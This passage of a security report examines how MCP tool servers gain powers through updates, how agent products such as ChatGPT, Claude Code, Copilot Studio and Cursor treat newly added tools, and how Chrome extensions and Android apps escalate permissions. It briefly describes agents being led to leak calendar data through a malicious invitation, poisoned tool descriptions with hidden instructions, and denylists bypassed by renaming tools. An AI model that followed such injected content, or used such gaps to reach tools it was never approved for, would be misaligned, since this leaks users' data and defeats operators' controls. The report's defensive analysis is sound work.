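Across those pairs, the servers added 907 tools, an average of 1.6 per update, although a few large servers could account for many of them. The additions did not necessarily expand what any agent could do. The study also does not separate tools that only read from tools that can change something.

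Ameur and colleagues found 580 backward-compatible changes to the schemas of existing tools, meaning that every call the old version accepted still worked. Of these changes, 412 also made the tool accept something new, such as an extra parameter, a wider range of values or fields that the schema did not list. Programmers usually regard backward-compatible changes as safe.

Many of these additions are harmless, like a parameter that limits the number of search results. So the researchers separately counted parameters that carry authority, meaning their values can change what the tool acts on, where data goes, whose account it uses or how it runs. At least 76 of the compatible changes added or widened such a parameter. In version 0.1.35 of Desktop Commander, for example, the tool for running commands gained a `shell` parameter, which lets the agent choose the program that interprets its commands.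 A rule written to block dangerous commands in one shell may not work in another. Firecrawl gained a parameter for a web address where the tool can send data.

These changes were concentrated in a few servers. A program that looked for suspicious parameter names flagged 84 changes, all in six servers, with 62 of them in two packages. One, a server for automating mobile phones, had added two parameters for local file paths to 37 tools. None of the flagged changes were in the official reference servers. Among servers from other publishers, 20 of 228 updates (about 9%) contained flagged changes.

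The researchers acknowledge that their sample, which leaves out remote servers, is too small and selective to support a rate for all servers. The count of 76 also depends on judgement. Two researchers labelled the parameters separately and agreed on 84%, and the third settled the rest. Still, the study shows that popular servers add powers through updates that a standard compatibility check would pass.

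### What changed tools do to an agent's work

A new tool can affect an agent that never needed it. Liu and colleagues tested this with 201 tasks on 123 servers. They had an AI model rewrite the servers' code in five rounds, using the kinds of change they had found in real releases. Each rewrite was supposed to keep the original functions working. A second model scored, from 1 to 10, how well agents completed the tasks.

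| Model | Original servers | After five rounds | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.24 | 13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.18 | 14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.77 | 5.3% |

Newer models have since replaced all three, and the smaller drop for Claude Opus 4.6 suggests that some models handle changes much better than others. Of the 11 kinds of change, adding a tool caused the largest drop, 0.96 points, while removing a tool caused a drop of only 0.13. The agents made about a third more errors in planning and in interpreting results, but they did not choose unsuitable tools much more often.

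In one task, an agent had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. With the original server, it asked for all tickets between the two cities and got a perfect score. A revised parameter description then mentioned that another tool could look up station codes. The agent stayed within its permissions, but it looked up the codes, searched between just two stations and missed the other trains, which brought its score down to 5.

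Liu and colleagues also ran 86 tasks on real versions of the servers. GPT-5.4 scored 7.56 on current versions and 6.63 on older ones, which is 12.3% lower. The gap was 11.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 4.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. They say this confirms that real updates cause the same trouble as their simulated ones.

That reading is doubtful, because the agents did better on the newer versions. If the tasks came from the current servers, as the benchmark's design suggests, the older versions may have lacked tools that the tasks required. The simulated changes are better evidence that a growing tool list can disrupt an agent, though they also start from servers that matched the tasks.

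### The missing count of live tools

A useful study would collect tool lists from the same live remote servers every week and record which new tools can change data. No published study has done this on a large scale, but several have done part of it.

*MCP-Eco* (Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) assembled 284,845 tool records, some by querying live servers. The collection is a single snapshot from June 2026, though the researchers plan to keep successive versions in later releases. *Ads for Agents* (2026), a larger study of advertising in tool results, obtained lists from 101,363 live endpoints, with almost 1.2 million tool entries. To avoid causing damage in its tests, the study selected tools whose labels or names suggested they were safe to call, which made up 39% of the total. A repeated survey could use a similar method to get a first estimate of how many new tools can change something,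 though labels and names can both mislead.

*Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (2026), by another group, compares observations of the same live servers from October and November 2026, but it tracks which protocol version the servers support, not which tools they offer.

Changes are hard to survey partly because many servers do not stay online. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that 193 of 464 live servers were unreachable about three days later. Liu and colleagues tested 1,869 hosted servers weekly for three months, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. A survey has to avoid counting every outage as a removal of tools and every recovery as an addition. It would also miss servers that show their tools only to logged-in customers. A list of tool definitions would not reveal changes in behaviour, such as those *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found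 in 7 of 59 tools whose versions had stayed fixed.

In *How are AI agents used?*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, Stein (2026) examined 177,436 tools published between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein separated tools that read data or help with reasoning from "action" tools, which directly modify something, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Action tools' share of estimated use rose from 27% to 65%.

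The estimate relies on download figures for 3,854 servers, and a download does not show that an agent ever called a tool. The rise also reflects which servers people chose, particularly those that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer, and would have happened even if no existing server had added a tool. Still, the trend suggests that an unreviewed tool matters more now than in 2024, because agents' tools are more often able to act.

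Operators could supply much of the missing information themselves. Coralogix's *MCP tool catalog changelog* (2026) recorded 57 tools on 16 July. A week later it reported three additions and 13 removals, including several tools for creating, updating and deleting evaluations of AI applications. The total fell, but a customer would still have had three new tools to review. Each entry links to the tools concerned, so the customer could find them without comparing two lists.

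## What do agent products do by default when a new tool appears?

When an operator adds a tool, the client's default setting for new tools determines whether that tool is on, off, or on only after someone approves its use. Vendors disagree about the right default, and some use different defaults for different products. They also change these settings often, so the descriptions below follow their documentation as of early December 2026.

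### ChatGPT's frozen snapshot

Companies and universities that buy ChatGPT for their staff manage it through a shared workspace. An administrator can connect the workspace to a custom server built by the organization or by anyone else. According to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT keeps a "frozen" snapshot of the tools and inputs the server offered when an administrator first approved it. Later changes by the server's developer have no effect in the workspace until an administrator reviews and publishes them.

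OpenAI calls a connected service an "app" and its tools "actions". To update an app, an administrator presses "Refresh" in its settings. ChatGPT then fetches the current list of actions, shows changes to existing ones as a diff (a marked-up comparison of old and new), and leaves every new action off. Administrators on the Enterprise and Edu plans can then switch on individual new actions. Business plan administrators can also refresh the list, but OpenAI describes control over individual actions only for Enterprise and Edu.

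ChatGPT's snapshot works well in the office calendar example. When the operator adds `share_calendar_publicly`, the model does not see the tool's definition, and an Enterprise administrator who refreshes the snapshot months later still has to enable the tool. The snapshot also blocks new parameters on existing tools, such as an `owner` field that would let `search_events` read a colleague's calendar.

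The drawback is that the snapshot becomes outdated when the live server changes. If the operator makes a time zone compulsory in `search_events`, the model still uses the old schema and omits it, so the server rejects the call. OpenAI warns of such errors but says backward-compatible changes may keep working. ChatGPT does not prompt the user to update or alert administrators that an app needs review, so calendar search could stay broken until someone reports the problem to an administrator.

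App developer Shay-NoodleSeed complains in *MCP App updates / notification*, a post on OpenAI's forum, that after an update an app "simply stops working" for existing users, who assume it is broken when they only need to reconnect it. Someone replied that this is a known limitation.

The missing alert probably also makes reviews worse. An administrator who refreshes because staff are complaining is trying to restore calendar search, and may not read the rest of the diff carefully.

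### The "New actions" setting

Many ChatGPT apps have a separate setting for actions that arrive later. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* lists three choices under "New actions":

- "Enable all new actions"
- "Only enable new read actions"
- "Disable new actions"

The last choice leaves existing actions as they were. Some apps don't offer the setting, so administrators can control access to those apps but not what happens to their new actions. In July 2026, OpenAI still showed the setting only to administrators who had picked a "Custom" set of actions, not to those who had allowed all actions or all read actions.

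OpenAI does not state which choice is the default. One clue is what happened when it moved its Google Docs, Sheets and Slides actions into the Google Drive app. The added actions were off for Enterprise and Edu workspaces until an administrator enabled them, and on for Business workspaces. Whole apps have roughly the same defaults. A Business administrator should therefore check the setting rather than assume that new actions are off.

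The middle choice depends on which actions count as read-only, and OpenAI doesn't explain who decides that either. ChatGPT might rely on the server's own label, which clients are supposed to distrust under the protocol, or on a classification by OpenAI. OpenAI reviews the apps in its approved registry but makes customers responsible for checking custom ones. If ChatGPT relies on the server's label, falsely labeling a tool as read-only is enough to switch it on.

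Some risky tools would still get through even if every label were correct. For example, the web-page tool `preview_link` could reasonably be labeled as a read, but a malicious invitation could cause an agent to leak private appointments through it.

An enabled action may still need approval for each call. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four permission levels: "Always ask", "Allow read actions", "Allow low-risk actions" and "Allow all actions". "Allow low-risk actions" applies unless another policy overrides it, and the standard workspace-wide menu does not offer "Allow all actions". OpenAI says changes to sharing settings may need extra review. So under "Allow low-risk actions", a call to `share_calendar_publicly` would probably trigger a prompt or a refusal, even in a workspace that enables all new actions.

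These levels apply only to ChatGPT conversations. For OpenAI's Workspace Agents, whoever builds the agent chooses its actions and decides when it must ask.

### Approving a permission before the tool exists

A company can also approve access for an unreleased tool. ChatGPT's apps for Outlook, Teams and SharePoint reach company data through the Microsoft Graph programming interface. Some of their actions need permissions that only an administrator of the company's identity system, Microsoft Entra, can grant.

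Before making the request, a ChatGPT administrator can review each permission and the actions that use it. The list includes actions marked "Upcoming", which are not yet available but which OpenAI says it includes for advance review. In the model P = O ∩ E ∩ A, the authorised set A grows before the offered set O does.

Advance approval spares the company a second round of consent, and the reviewer at least sees the planned action's name. But nobody can test the action before it exists, and the finished version may do more than the reviewer expected. Microsoft's final confirmation screen has no checkbox for each permission, so the Entra administrator must accept or cancel the whole request. The ChatGPT administrator can remove some optional permissions beforehand, but can remove a required one only by disabling every selected action that needs it.

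ChatGPT checks its own action settings even after somebody has granted the permission an action needs, so the "New actions" setting is the main remaining barrier. With "Disable new actions", the upcoming action stays off until an administrator enables it. With "Enable all new actions", the action could become available on release day because of a permission granted months earlier, although some users may have to reconnect their accounts and individual calls may still need approval. Changing the setting afterwards does not withdraw the permission at Microsoft.

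### Anthropic's two defaults

Anthropic offers developers two ways to connect its model, Claude, to tool servers. With Managed Agents, Anthropic runs the agent in sessions that the developer's program starts and follows. With the Messages API, a more basic interface, the program sends Claude a request and gets a response. Both show Claude every tool on a server by default, but they handle calls to those tools differently.

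Managed Agents has three permission policies. Under `always_allow` a tool runs at once, under `always_ask` the session pauses for approval, and under `auto` Anthropic's system judges each call. Anthropic's *Permission policies* sets `always_ask` as the default for tools from MCP servers so that new tools "do not run in your application without approval".

The agent's built-in tools default to `always_allow`, including one that runs shell commands and can do far more damage than most calendar tools. This default makes more sense if the concern is who can change a tool, not just how much damage it can do. Anthropic maintains the built-in tools, whereas an outside operator can add tools to an MCP server at any time.

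A developer can turn off this protection with one line of configuration. Anthropic's own sample configuration applies `always_allow` to a whole GitHub server, which would also cover any tools GitHub adds later. For stricter control, Anthropic's *MCP connector* guide for Managed Agents recommends setting `default_config.enabled` to `false` and enabling the wanted tools by name, so that any tools the server's operator adds "stay off until you review them".

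The Messages API has no setting that requires approval before these tools run. Anthropic's *MCP connector* guide lists two settings for each tool. `enabled` is `true` by default, and `defer_loading` only delays when the model receives the tool's description. The API's response contains both the call and its result, so the developer's program receives the call only after the server has carried it out. A new tool can therefore run without approval the first time the model calls it.

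Since September 2026, a beta feature has let developers copy a server's tool list into their own settings, after which the API no longer fetches the list from the server. The feature is opt-in, and the default has not changed.

The same guide describes a denylist, which enables every tool except those it names. Anthropic recommends denying write or destructive tools "when building read-only assistants". Its sample configuration for a Google calendar server disables `delete_all_events` and `share_calendar_publicly`. This works only if the developer knows about both tools when writing the list.

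### A read-only calendar assistant after an update

Suppose a developer follows that advice when the calendar server offers only `search_events` and `delete_all_events`. Denying the deletion tool makes the assistant read-only. Months later, the operator adds `share_calendar_publicly` and `preview_link`. The table shows what happens under different settings, assuming that the credential is broad enough for both new tools and that nobody has saved an approval covering the whole server.

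| Setting | `share_calendar_publicly` | `preview_link` |
|---|---|---|
| Denylist naming `delete_all_events` | Runs without asking | Runs without asking |
| Allowlist naming `search_events` | Stays off | Stays off |
| Ask first | Model sees it, but each call waits for a person | Model sees it, but each call waits for a person |
| Frozen snapshot, with new actions off after a refresh | Stays off until an administrator refreshes and enables it | Stays off until an administrator refreshes and enables it |
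| Only new read actions | Stays off if classed as a write | Comes on if classed as a read |

In the last row, "comes on" means the model can use the tool. A separate permission level determines whether each call needs approval.

The denylist fails because it blocks one tool and the configuration has no general rule against writing. This kept the assistant read-only with the server's original tools, but not with new ones that can write.

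Renaming a tool can also get it past the denylist. If the operator changes `delete_all_events` to `clear_calendar`, the old entry no longer matches any tool and the assistant can delete events. Anthropic logs a warning on its own systems but returns no error, because some servers' tools aren't always available. With an allowlist, a renamed tool stops working, which is inconvenient but easy to notice. Because a denylist can include unknown names, a developer can deny a tool before it exists, but only by guessing its name.

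An allowlist would have been no harder to write here. The developer would set the default to `false` and enable `search_events`. Anthropic's guide also shows this pattern with a calendar server, so its advice to use a denylist for read-only assistants is hard to justify. The advice in the Managed Agents guide is better.

Claude's connectors link an organisation's staff to outside services. According to Anthropic's guidance, administrators can set write and delete tools to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". Blocking them keeps the connector read-only. Anthropic does not explain in that guidance whether the block also applies to write tools added later.

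### Approvals that cover a whole server

Ask-first products also let people save approvals to avoid answering the same question repeatedly. How well these products handle a new tool depends on how much the saved approval covers.

In Claude Code, a rule that allows `mcp__calendar__search_events` covers only that tool. The rules `mcp__calendar` and `mcp__calendar__*` cover every tool on a server named `calendar`, so Claude Code could use the sharing tool without a prompt once it was loaded. A wildcard can also cover part of a server, as in `mcp__github__get_*`, but then whether a new tool needs approval depends on the name the server's operator gives it.

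Claude Code ignores an allow rule as broad as `mcp__*`, which would approve all servers at once. It applies deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, so a company can approve a server and still require a prompt for its dangerous tools. But the company has to name those tools or match them with a pattern. As with a denylist, a new dangerous tool that no rule matches will run without a prompt.

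Administrators can centrally restrict which servers Claude Code connects to, using the lists `allowedMcpServers` and `deniedMcpServers`. Each entry identifies a server by its address, launch command or name, and neither list has entries for tools. A remote server therefore stays approved when its operator adds a tool. A launch command must match exactly, but a command without a version number can still start a newer release. Anthropic warns that matching by name provides no security, because users choose the names.

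An update to the client can also change what these lists do. Some administrators used the allowlist to stop certain servers in a company-wide configuration file from loading. Newer versions of Claude Code no longer check most of those servers against the allowlist, and Anthropic warns that they will start loading after the upgrade "with no prompt or notice" unless the administrator blocks them another way. More servers are then enabled even though neither their operators nor the administrator changed anything.

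Visual Studio Code also lets users connect a tool to GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, without approving the tool's actions, according to Microsoft's *Use tools with agents*. New sessions normally start with "Manual permissions", which requires confirmation for any action that the user's settings don't already approve. But according to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, a user can tick one box to trust all tools from a server. Microsoft does not say whether this includes tools the server adds later.

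A shared project can also add a whole server to Visual Studio Code. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* warns that once a user trusts a project, the servers in its configuration files can start without a separate trust prompt. It advises users to review those files first, including changes made by colleagues.

Cursor's allowlist uses pairs of server and tool names. In Cursor's *permissions.json reference*, `github:*` approves every tool on the GitHub server. An entry such as `*:search_events` would approve any tool with that name on any server, so a tool on a newly connected server could run without a prompt if it had the same name. Cursor describes the allowlist as a convenience, not a security guarantee.

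Cursor used to ask the user before running a tool outside the list. An editor update, version 3.6, changed the default, and those calls now go to a safety classifier, a model that judges whether they can run. A new tool may therefore run without any person seeing the call.

The command-line version of GitHub Copilot lets users approve individual tools on a server. An example in GitHub's *Allowing tools* approves `create_issue` and `delete_issue` on one server by name, and a deny rule overrides any approval. Naming each tool takes longer, but the approval doesn't cover new tools the server adds later.

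### Microsoft's move to live tool lists

Copilot Studio is Microsoft's product for building company agents. According to Microsoft's *Add tools and resources from a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server*, the "Allow all" toggle and every tool are on when a builder adds a server. To turn off a single tool, the builder must first turn off "Allow all", and any tool added after that is off by default.

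In the calendar assistant example, a builder who turns off `delete_all_events` in Copilot Studio also blocks the later sharing tool, perhaps without intending to. A developer who disables the same tool in Anthropic's Messages API still gets the sharing tool. But a Copilot Studio builder who is happy with all the current tools has no reason to touch the toggle, and so gets future tools too.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, is moving from a fixed tool list to one that updates automatically. Until recently, developers had to package an agent's tool list with the agent, and any change meant submitting, validating and publishing the agent again. With "dynamic tool discovery", Microsoft fetches the list from the server in each session and compares it with the last known one. Automated classifiers check new and changed tools for harmful content and hidden instructions,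 and Copilot activates those that pass.

The feature began with agents that Microsoft publishes, and support for other companies' agents is to follow. Microsoft expected to complete the first wave by the end of June 2026, according to itelio's copy of its notice to administrators, *Introducing dynamic tool discovery for MCP-based agents and connectors*.

Administrators cannot turn off dynamic discovery by itself. They see a banner in the agent's details saying that its tools can change, and they can block the agent or limit who may use it. Microsoft's *Dynamic Tool Discovery for Declarative Agents and Federated Copilot Connectors* promises customers "full control over agent deployment", but although administrators control whether staff get the agent, they cannot control which new tools come with it.

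Microsoft argues that its checks preserve the assurances customers had when the agent was published. The checks may well catch a poisoned description, as in Microsoft's scenario about unpaid invoices. But an accurately described `share_calendar_publicly` tool contains nothing for such a classifier to catch, and whether a company wants its staff calendars on the internet depends on that company's policy.

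### The case for leaving new tools on

The main argument for permissive defaults is that someone has to maintain a fixed tool list. When Microsoft released MCP support in Copilot Studio, it promised agents whose actions update automatically, "dramatically cutting down on manual upkeep". The company estimates that changing a fixed list in Microsoft 365 Copilot takes days to weeks. Removing a tool is subject to the same delay, so a live list can be safer when an operator needs to withdraw a dangerous one. A live list can also differ by user, so that a manager gets tools that a clerk does not.

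Smaller delays cause trouble too. Zapier's server lets customers add their own tools, which don't always appear right away. Its help page *Tools missing in client* tells ChatGPT users to press "Refresh tools", whereas Claude picks up the change automatically within a few hours. In *Clear MCP Tool Cache / Force Refresh*, a developer on Cursor's forum complains that they can't tell whether a test is using the current tool definitions or old ones. The reply recommends quitting the program completely. Like a snapshot, Cursor's stored copy delays changes, but it doesn't give anyone a chance to review them.

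Asking for approval first works especially badly for agents that run unattended. A Managed Agents session that needs approval waits indefinitely. In *How to auto-approve specific local MCP tools (bypass “Accept” prompt) in Antigravity?*, a user of Google's coding tool says that background work is impossible because Antigravity requests approval every time the agent writes to a log, and asks how to stop it. Such users have a strong incentive to approve the whole server.

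These are good arguments for updating existing tools quickly, but weaker ones for switching on new tools. An agent that was already doing its job did not need the new tool. The errors in ChatGPT come mainly from old definitions of existing actions, and a client could update those while leaving new actions off. New tools can also disrupt work, as they did in the simulated updates by Liu and colleagues.

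The exception is a new tool that replaces an old one. If the operator splits `search_events` into two tools and removes the original, calendar search stops working in a client that keeps both new tools off, until someone notices the change and approves them. Such replacements are probably common, since developers often remove old tools, though they don't replace all of them.

Mistakenly enabling a new tool is harder to undo than mistakenly leaving it off. Anthropic tells administrators that widening a connector's access doesn't disrupt staff, while narrowing it breaks the workflows they have built. A company that leaves a new tool off can enable it as soon as somebody asks. If the tool arrives switched on, staff may already depend on it by the time anyone reviews it.

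## How do browser extensions and mobile apps handle updates that ask for more?

Chrome and Android both update installed software automatically, and both sometimes ask the user when a new version requires more access. Google makes both, but their rules for when to ask differ, and Google has changed Android's rules several times. On either system, an update can gain considerable power without anyone seeing a prompt.

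### How Chrome updates an extension

A browser extension is a small program that adds a feature to the browser, such as blocking advertisements. Its manifest, a file in the extension, lists the permissions it needs. Some permissions give it access to a browser feature, such as bookmarks or browsing history. Others, called host permissions, specify the websites where it may work. When a user installs the extension, Chrome shows warnings for the more sensitive permissions.

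From then on, new versions arrive without the user doing anything. Chrome checks for them at startup and every few hours, according to Google's *The Chrome Extension update lifecycle*. WonderProxy's *Browser extensions update whenever they feel like it* gives the interval as five hours, based on the source code of Chrome 139. Chrome downloads the new version and installs it once the extension is idle, meaning its background script has stopped and none of its own pages are open. A very busy extension may not update until the browser restarts.

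Chrome keeps a record of every permission the user has granted to an extension and not revoked, according to *Extension Permissions*, part of the internal documentation of Chromium, the open-source project behind the browser. When the extension updates, Chrome compares the warnings those permissions produce with the warnings the new version's permissions produce. If the new version adds a warning, Chrome disables the extension and notifies the user, who can accept the new permissions and turn it back on. Otherwise, the new version runs.

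### Additions that bring no warning

Because Chrome compares warnings, not permissions, an update can add any permission that has no warning. Some of these are harmless, such as `storage`, which lets an extension save its settings. Others are more powerful when combined with site access. Google's *Permissions* lists no warning for `cookies`, `scripting` or `webRequest`, which let an extension read the cookies that keep people logged in, insert code into pages and watch network requests. These depend on host permissions, which grant access to sites, so Chrome relies on the site-access warning to cover them. An extension that was given access to a bank's website to enlarge the text can add `cookies` in an update without prompting the user.

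Chrome also omits a warning when a broader one already covers it. An extension that can read the user's history can add access to the list of most visited sites without a new warning, and one with access to every google.com site can add `maps.google.com` in the same way. According to Google's *Permission warning guidelines*, the `tabs` warning does not appear if the extension also requests access to all sites.

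This rule can also hide larger additions. The `proxy` permission, which controls the route the browser's traffic takes, carries the warning "Read and change all your data on all websites". An extension with access to all sites already has that warning, so Chromium's rule lets it add `proxy` without a prompt.

A user's consent to a permission remains in effect after an extension drops it. If version 1 of an extension needs a permission, version 2 drops it and version 3 brings it back, anyone who installed version 1 gets version 3 without being asked. Someone who first installed version 2 has to approve the permission. Optional permissions, which an extension requests while running, work similarly. Once the user accepts the first prompt, the extension can give up the permission and take it back later without another prompt.

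| Change in the new version | What Chrome does |
|---|---|
| Adds access to browsing history | Disables the extension until the user accepts |
| Adds `cookies` | Updates silently |
| Adds one site within a group of sites it can already reach | Updates silently |
| Restores a permission the user granted to an earlier version | Updates silently |
| Adds an optional permission | Updates silently, then asks when the extension first requests it |
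| Adds new code under the same permissions | Updates silently |

Developers have a strong reason to avoid permission changes that prompt users for approval. Maddock's *I lost 50,000 Chrome extension users after adding required permissions* describes an update that needed access to the settings for cookies, cameras and microphones. Chrome disabled the extension and asked its users to approve the change. The extension lost 50,000 users within days, compared with about 700 uninstalls on an ordinary day. Some of those users presumably read the request and refused, but anyone who overlooked the notice also ended up without the extension.

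The easiest way for developers to avoid such losses is to request every permission at the start, but Google's store forbids requesting a permission for a feature that doesn't exist yet. In a Chromium Blog post, Google also told developers to switch to narrower permissions where possible before a new policy took effect on 15 October 2019. A reviewer still has to judge what an extension needs, which is hard when a broad permission has a legitimate use.

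### The same access for a new purpose

Access to all sites is the broadest common permission of this kind. Google's *Declare permissions* lists what host permissions allow, including inserting scripts into pages, reading cookies and monitoring network requests. An extension that darkens web pages at night needs this access because it has to alter every page. An update that copies the user's email as it appears on screen needs the same access, so Chrome shows no new warning.

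The Web Store requires each extension to have a single purpose. Human and automated reviewers have to enforce that rule, because the browser can only restrict which sites and features the code can reach.

Users can narrow that reach themselves. Chrome lets them withhold site access that an extension requires, for instance by allowing it on one site only. Chromium's documentation then calculates the extension's working permissions as

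current = active ∩ (required ∪ optional) ∩ granted at run time

where "active" means the permissions the extension currently holds, and the last set contains what the user has allowed through these controls. With this restriction, the darkening extension could read email only if the user had let it run on the email site. The controls are somewhat coarse, though. A user may grant all of `google.com` to an extension that requested only its maps pages, and if a later version requests another part of the site, it gets that part automatically.

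### Extensions that turned harmful

The Great Suspender, an extension with about two million users, saved memory by pausing unused tabs. In June 2020 its creator, Dean Oemcke, handed it to a new maintainer. McConnell (2021), in *Malware in open-source web extensions*, recalls that the announcement mentioned a purchase but didn't identify the buyer. In October, the new owner released a version to the Chrome Web Store that differed from the public source code. This version had new permissions to intercept web requests, and it loaded a script from an outside domain that posed as a legitimate analytics service.

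McConnell doesn't report whether users had to approve those permissions. Google's current list shows no warning for `webRequest`, so an extension that could already reach every site would not now need approval to add it. It is also unclear what the script did. Investigators suspected advertising fraud and feared theft of logins, but the server sent a harmless version to anyone who requested the file directly.

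After about a month the owner released version 7.1.9 without the suspicious code. *The Great Suspender*, an entry in CNCF's catalogue of software supply-chain attacks, notes that the new permissions stayed in the manifest, so a later update could bring the code back unnoticed. Removing those permissions would not have helped existing users much, because Chrome would still have counted them as granted. McConnell says the October version also seems to have disabled automatic updating, which left most users on the malicious release until Google forcibly removed the extension on 4 February 2021.

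An attacker gained the ability to update the next extension without buying it. Cyberhaven makes software that guards company data, and its Chrome extension runs in its customers' browsers. Cyberhaven (2024) reports that the attacker sent a fake notice to the extension's listed support address. An employee followed the link to a genuine Google page and authorised an application called "Privacy Policy Extension". The employee's account had multi-factor authentication and Google's Advanced Protection, but no extra login check appeared because the attacker needed the employee's consent, not a password. The application then had permission to upload a new version of the extension.

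The attacker added malicious code to a clean copy of the extension, and the modified version passed the Web Store's review. It collected Facebook access tokens, cookies and details of advertising accounts. It also watched for QR codes on Facebook pages, which Cyberhaven thinks was meant to get around login checks.

Ting (2024), in *Cyberhaven's Chrome extension security incident and what we're doing about it*, gives the active period as 1:32 a.m. on 25 December to 2:50 a.m. on 26 December, Universal Time. That is just over 25 hours, long enough for a running browser to check for updates about five times. Only browsers that updated in that period received the code. Many office computers were presumably off on Christmas Day, which may have limited the damage. By 30 December, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing Campaign Targeting Chrome Browser Extensions* listed more than a dozen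 extensions besides Cyberhaven's that carried malicious code.

An attacker can also build an extension, gain users' trust, and later make it malicious. According to *4 Million Browsers Infected*, a December 2025 report by the security company Koi, a publisher it calls ShadyPanda ran five extensions that behaved legitimately for years. Three dated from 2018 or 2019, and one, Clean Master, had more than 200,000 installations and a "Featured" badge from Google. In mid-2024, when the five had about 300,000 users, an update turned them into backdoors that fetched new instructions every hour and could run any code the publisher sent.

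Koi's headline figure of 4.3 million users is much larger because it includes five extensions for Microsoft's Edge browser, which together had four million installations. Koi describes two of them as comprehensive spyware, including WeTab, which had three million installations. It doesn't say they were harmless until an update corrupted them, so only the smaller figure measures damage from a hostile update. Koi found the Edge extensions still available in Microsoft's store, but Microsoft later said it had removed them, according to Security Boulevard's *ShadyPanda’s Years-Long Browser Hack Infected 4.3 Million Users* (2025).

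Google's store reviewed and approved the malicious update in the Cyberhaven case. Koi, which sells monitoring for such software, blames stores that review an extension once and then stop watching it, but that doesn't explain this case.

Google's current extension format, Manifest V3, now bans code loaded from a remote server, which The Great Suspender's malicious release relied on. McConnell had pointed out that the ban would not have stopped Nano Defender, an ad-blocking companion with over 200,000 users that began collecting their data soon after its developer sold it. The ShadyPanda extensions included their own JavaScript interpreter, a program that runs other code, and used it to get around the browser's restrictions on scripts.

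### Finding bad updates by what they change

A store could look for suspicious updates by comparing each version with the previous one. Pantelaios, Nikiforakis and Kapravelos tried this in *You've Changed* (2020), using 922,684 versions of 209,653 Chrome extensions they collected between January 2014 and April 2020.

The researchers first needed known examples of extensions that had turned malicious. They searched 1.5 million user reviews for extensions whose ratings suddenly dropped and whose reviewers used words such as "malware" or "spyware". This produced many false alarms, because buggy releases also get bad ratings. After about two months of reading code by hand, they had 45 confirmed cases.

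They then reduced each update to the functions it added from a list of 55 browser functions that malicious extensions often abused. A program grouped updates with nearly the same additions. If a group contained one of the 45 known cases, the researchers inspected the other extensions in it. The method therefore doesn't depend on the code's names or exact wording, which an attacker can easily change.

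It turned up 143 malicious extensions in 21 groups. Of these, 64 were still in the store, with about 2.46 million users. Malicious versions had stayed online for 99 days on average. Many disappeared within a week, but those that survived the first week often lasted for months.

Only nine of these 143 extensions had reviews from real users that suggested something was wrong, so anyone relying on user complaints alone would have missed most of them. One extension, Pdf Converted Hub, had more than 800,000 users but only six ratings when Google removed it during the study's final month.

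The low rate of false alarms in the second stage, two out of 145, is encouraging but is little help in estimating how much the method misses. The method finds only updates that resemble a known bad one, and the researchers could look for the first examples only among the 2,256 extensions with at least 50 reviews. They also found nothing malicious in 100 extensions from groups without a known case, but a sample that small could easily miss something rare among thousands of groups.

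Attackers can also vary the code they add. *Time Is of the Essence* (Olsson, 2026) therefore links extensions that update at similar times, since a group that runs many extensions tends to update them together even when their code looks different. This would help detect a coordinated campaign, but the releases from a single stolen account like Cyberhaven's show no such pattern among themselves.

### What a company can lock

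Companies that manage their employees' browsers have stronger controls. An administrator can pin an extension to a particular version, which stops Chrome from updating it. A company that had pinned the previous version of Cyberhaven's extension would have avoided the malicious one, but it would also have missed every later fix until someone changed the pin. A company can also host its own copy of an extension and make Chrome fetch updates from there. This gives the company time to inspect each release but also makes it responsible for passing on security fixes.

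Chrome's enterprise policies can also block permissions and sites. If an administrator blocks a permission, Chrome won't load an extension that requires it and automatically refuses optional requests for it. If the administrator blocks a site, extensions can't insert scripts there, read its cookies or alter its web requests. The site block is particularly useful against an extension that changes its purpose, because it applies to every version of the code. But it protects only listed sites. A company that had listed only its payroll and email systems would still have exposed its Facebook advertising accounts to the Cyberhaven attacker.

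Companies often force-install an extension so that employees can't remove it. According to Google's policy documentation, Chrome then grants all the permissions the extension requests, including any that future versions add. The prompt that would normally stop such an update never appears, so a company that force-installs an extension without pinning its version or blocking permissions has less protection against added permissions than a home user.

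### Android before run-time prompts

When Android launched in 2008, users saw a list of the permissions an app requested before installing it, and had to accept them all or do without the app. Google's store later began updating apps automatically, but it held back an update with new permissions until the user approved it.

*Permission Evolution in the Android Ecosystem* (Wei, Gomez and colleagues, 2012) followed 237 third-party apps through successive versions and found that they tended to use more permissions over time. A growing share also requested permissions that their code didn't need. Android's own list of permissions was growing too, mainly to cover new hardware features. Google was not splitting broad permissions into narrower ones, which would have let apps ask for less.

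Few users examined the permission lists. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 308 Android users online and observed 25 others installing apps in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions during an installation. Only 3% of the online group correctly answered all three questions about what permissions allowed. In the laboratory group, 42% did not know that the permission screens existed.

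However, one in five laboratory participants could describe a specific occasion when permissions had made them cancel an installation. The rest had little reason to read the list, since it appeared after they had chosen the app and did not let them refuse individual permissions.

In mid-2014 Google shortened the permission lists by sorting permissions into groups, such as one for text messages. It also began requiring approval for an update only if the update requested a permission from a group the user had not yet accepted. Receiving and sending text messages were separate permissions in the same group, so an automatic update could give an app that could only receive messages the ability to send them.

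This spared users many prompts they would probably have accepted without reading, but it also removed the warning for the minority who did read them and relied on it. The groups also combined permissions by subject, with little regard for risk. Reading and deleting a file both involve files, but a user may well want to allow one and forbid the other.

### Run-time prompts and automatic grants

Android 6.0, which Google released in October 2015, replaced the list with separate questions. An app built for that version or a later one has to ask before it first uses the camera, for example, and the user can refuse and keep using the app. An update that adds a camera feature can install silently because the app doesn't ask until it tries to use the camera. For a while, developers could keep the old all-or-nothing list by building for an earlier version of Android. Google's store began refusing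 new apps and updates built that way in 2018.

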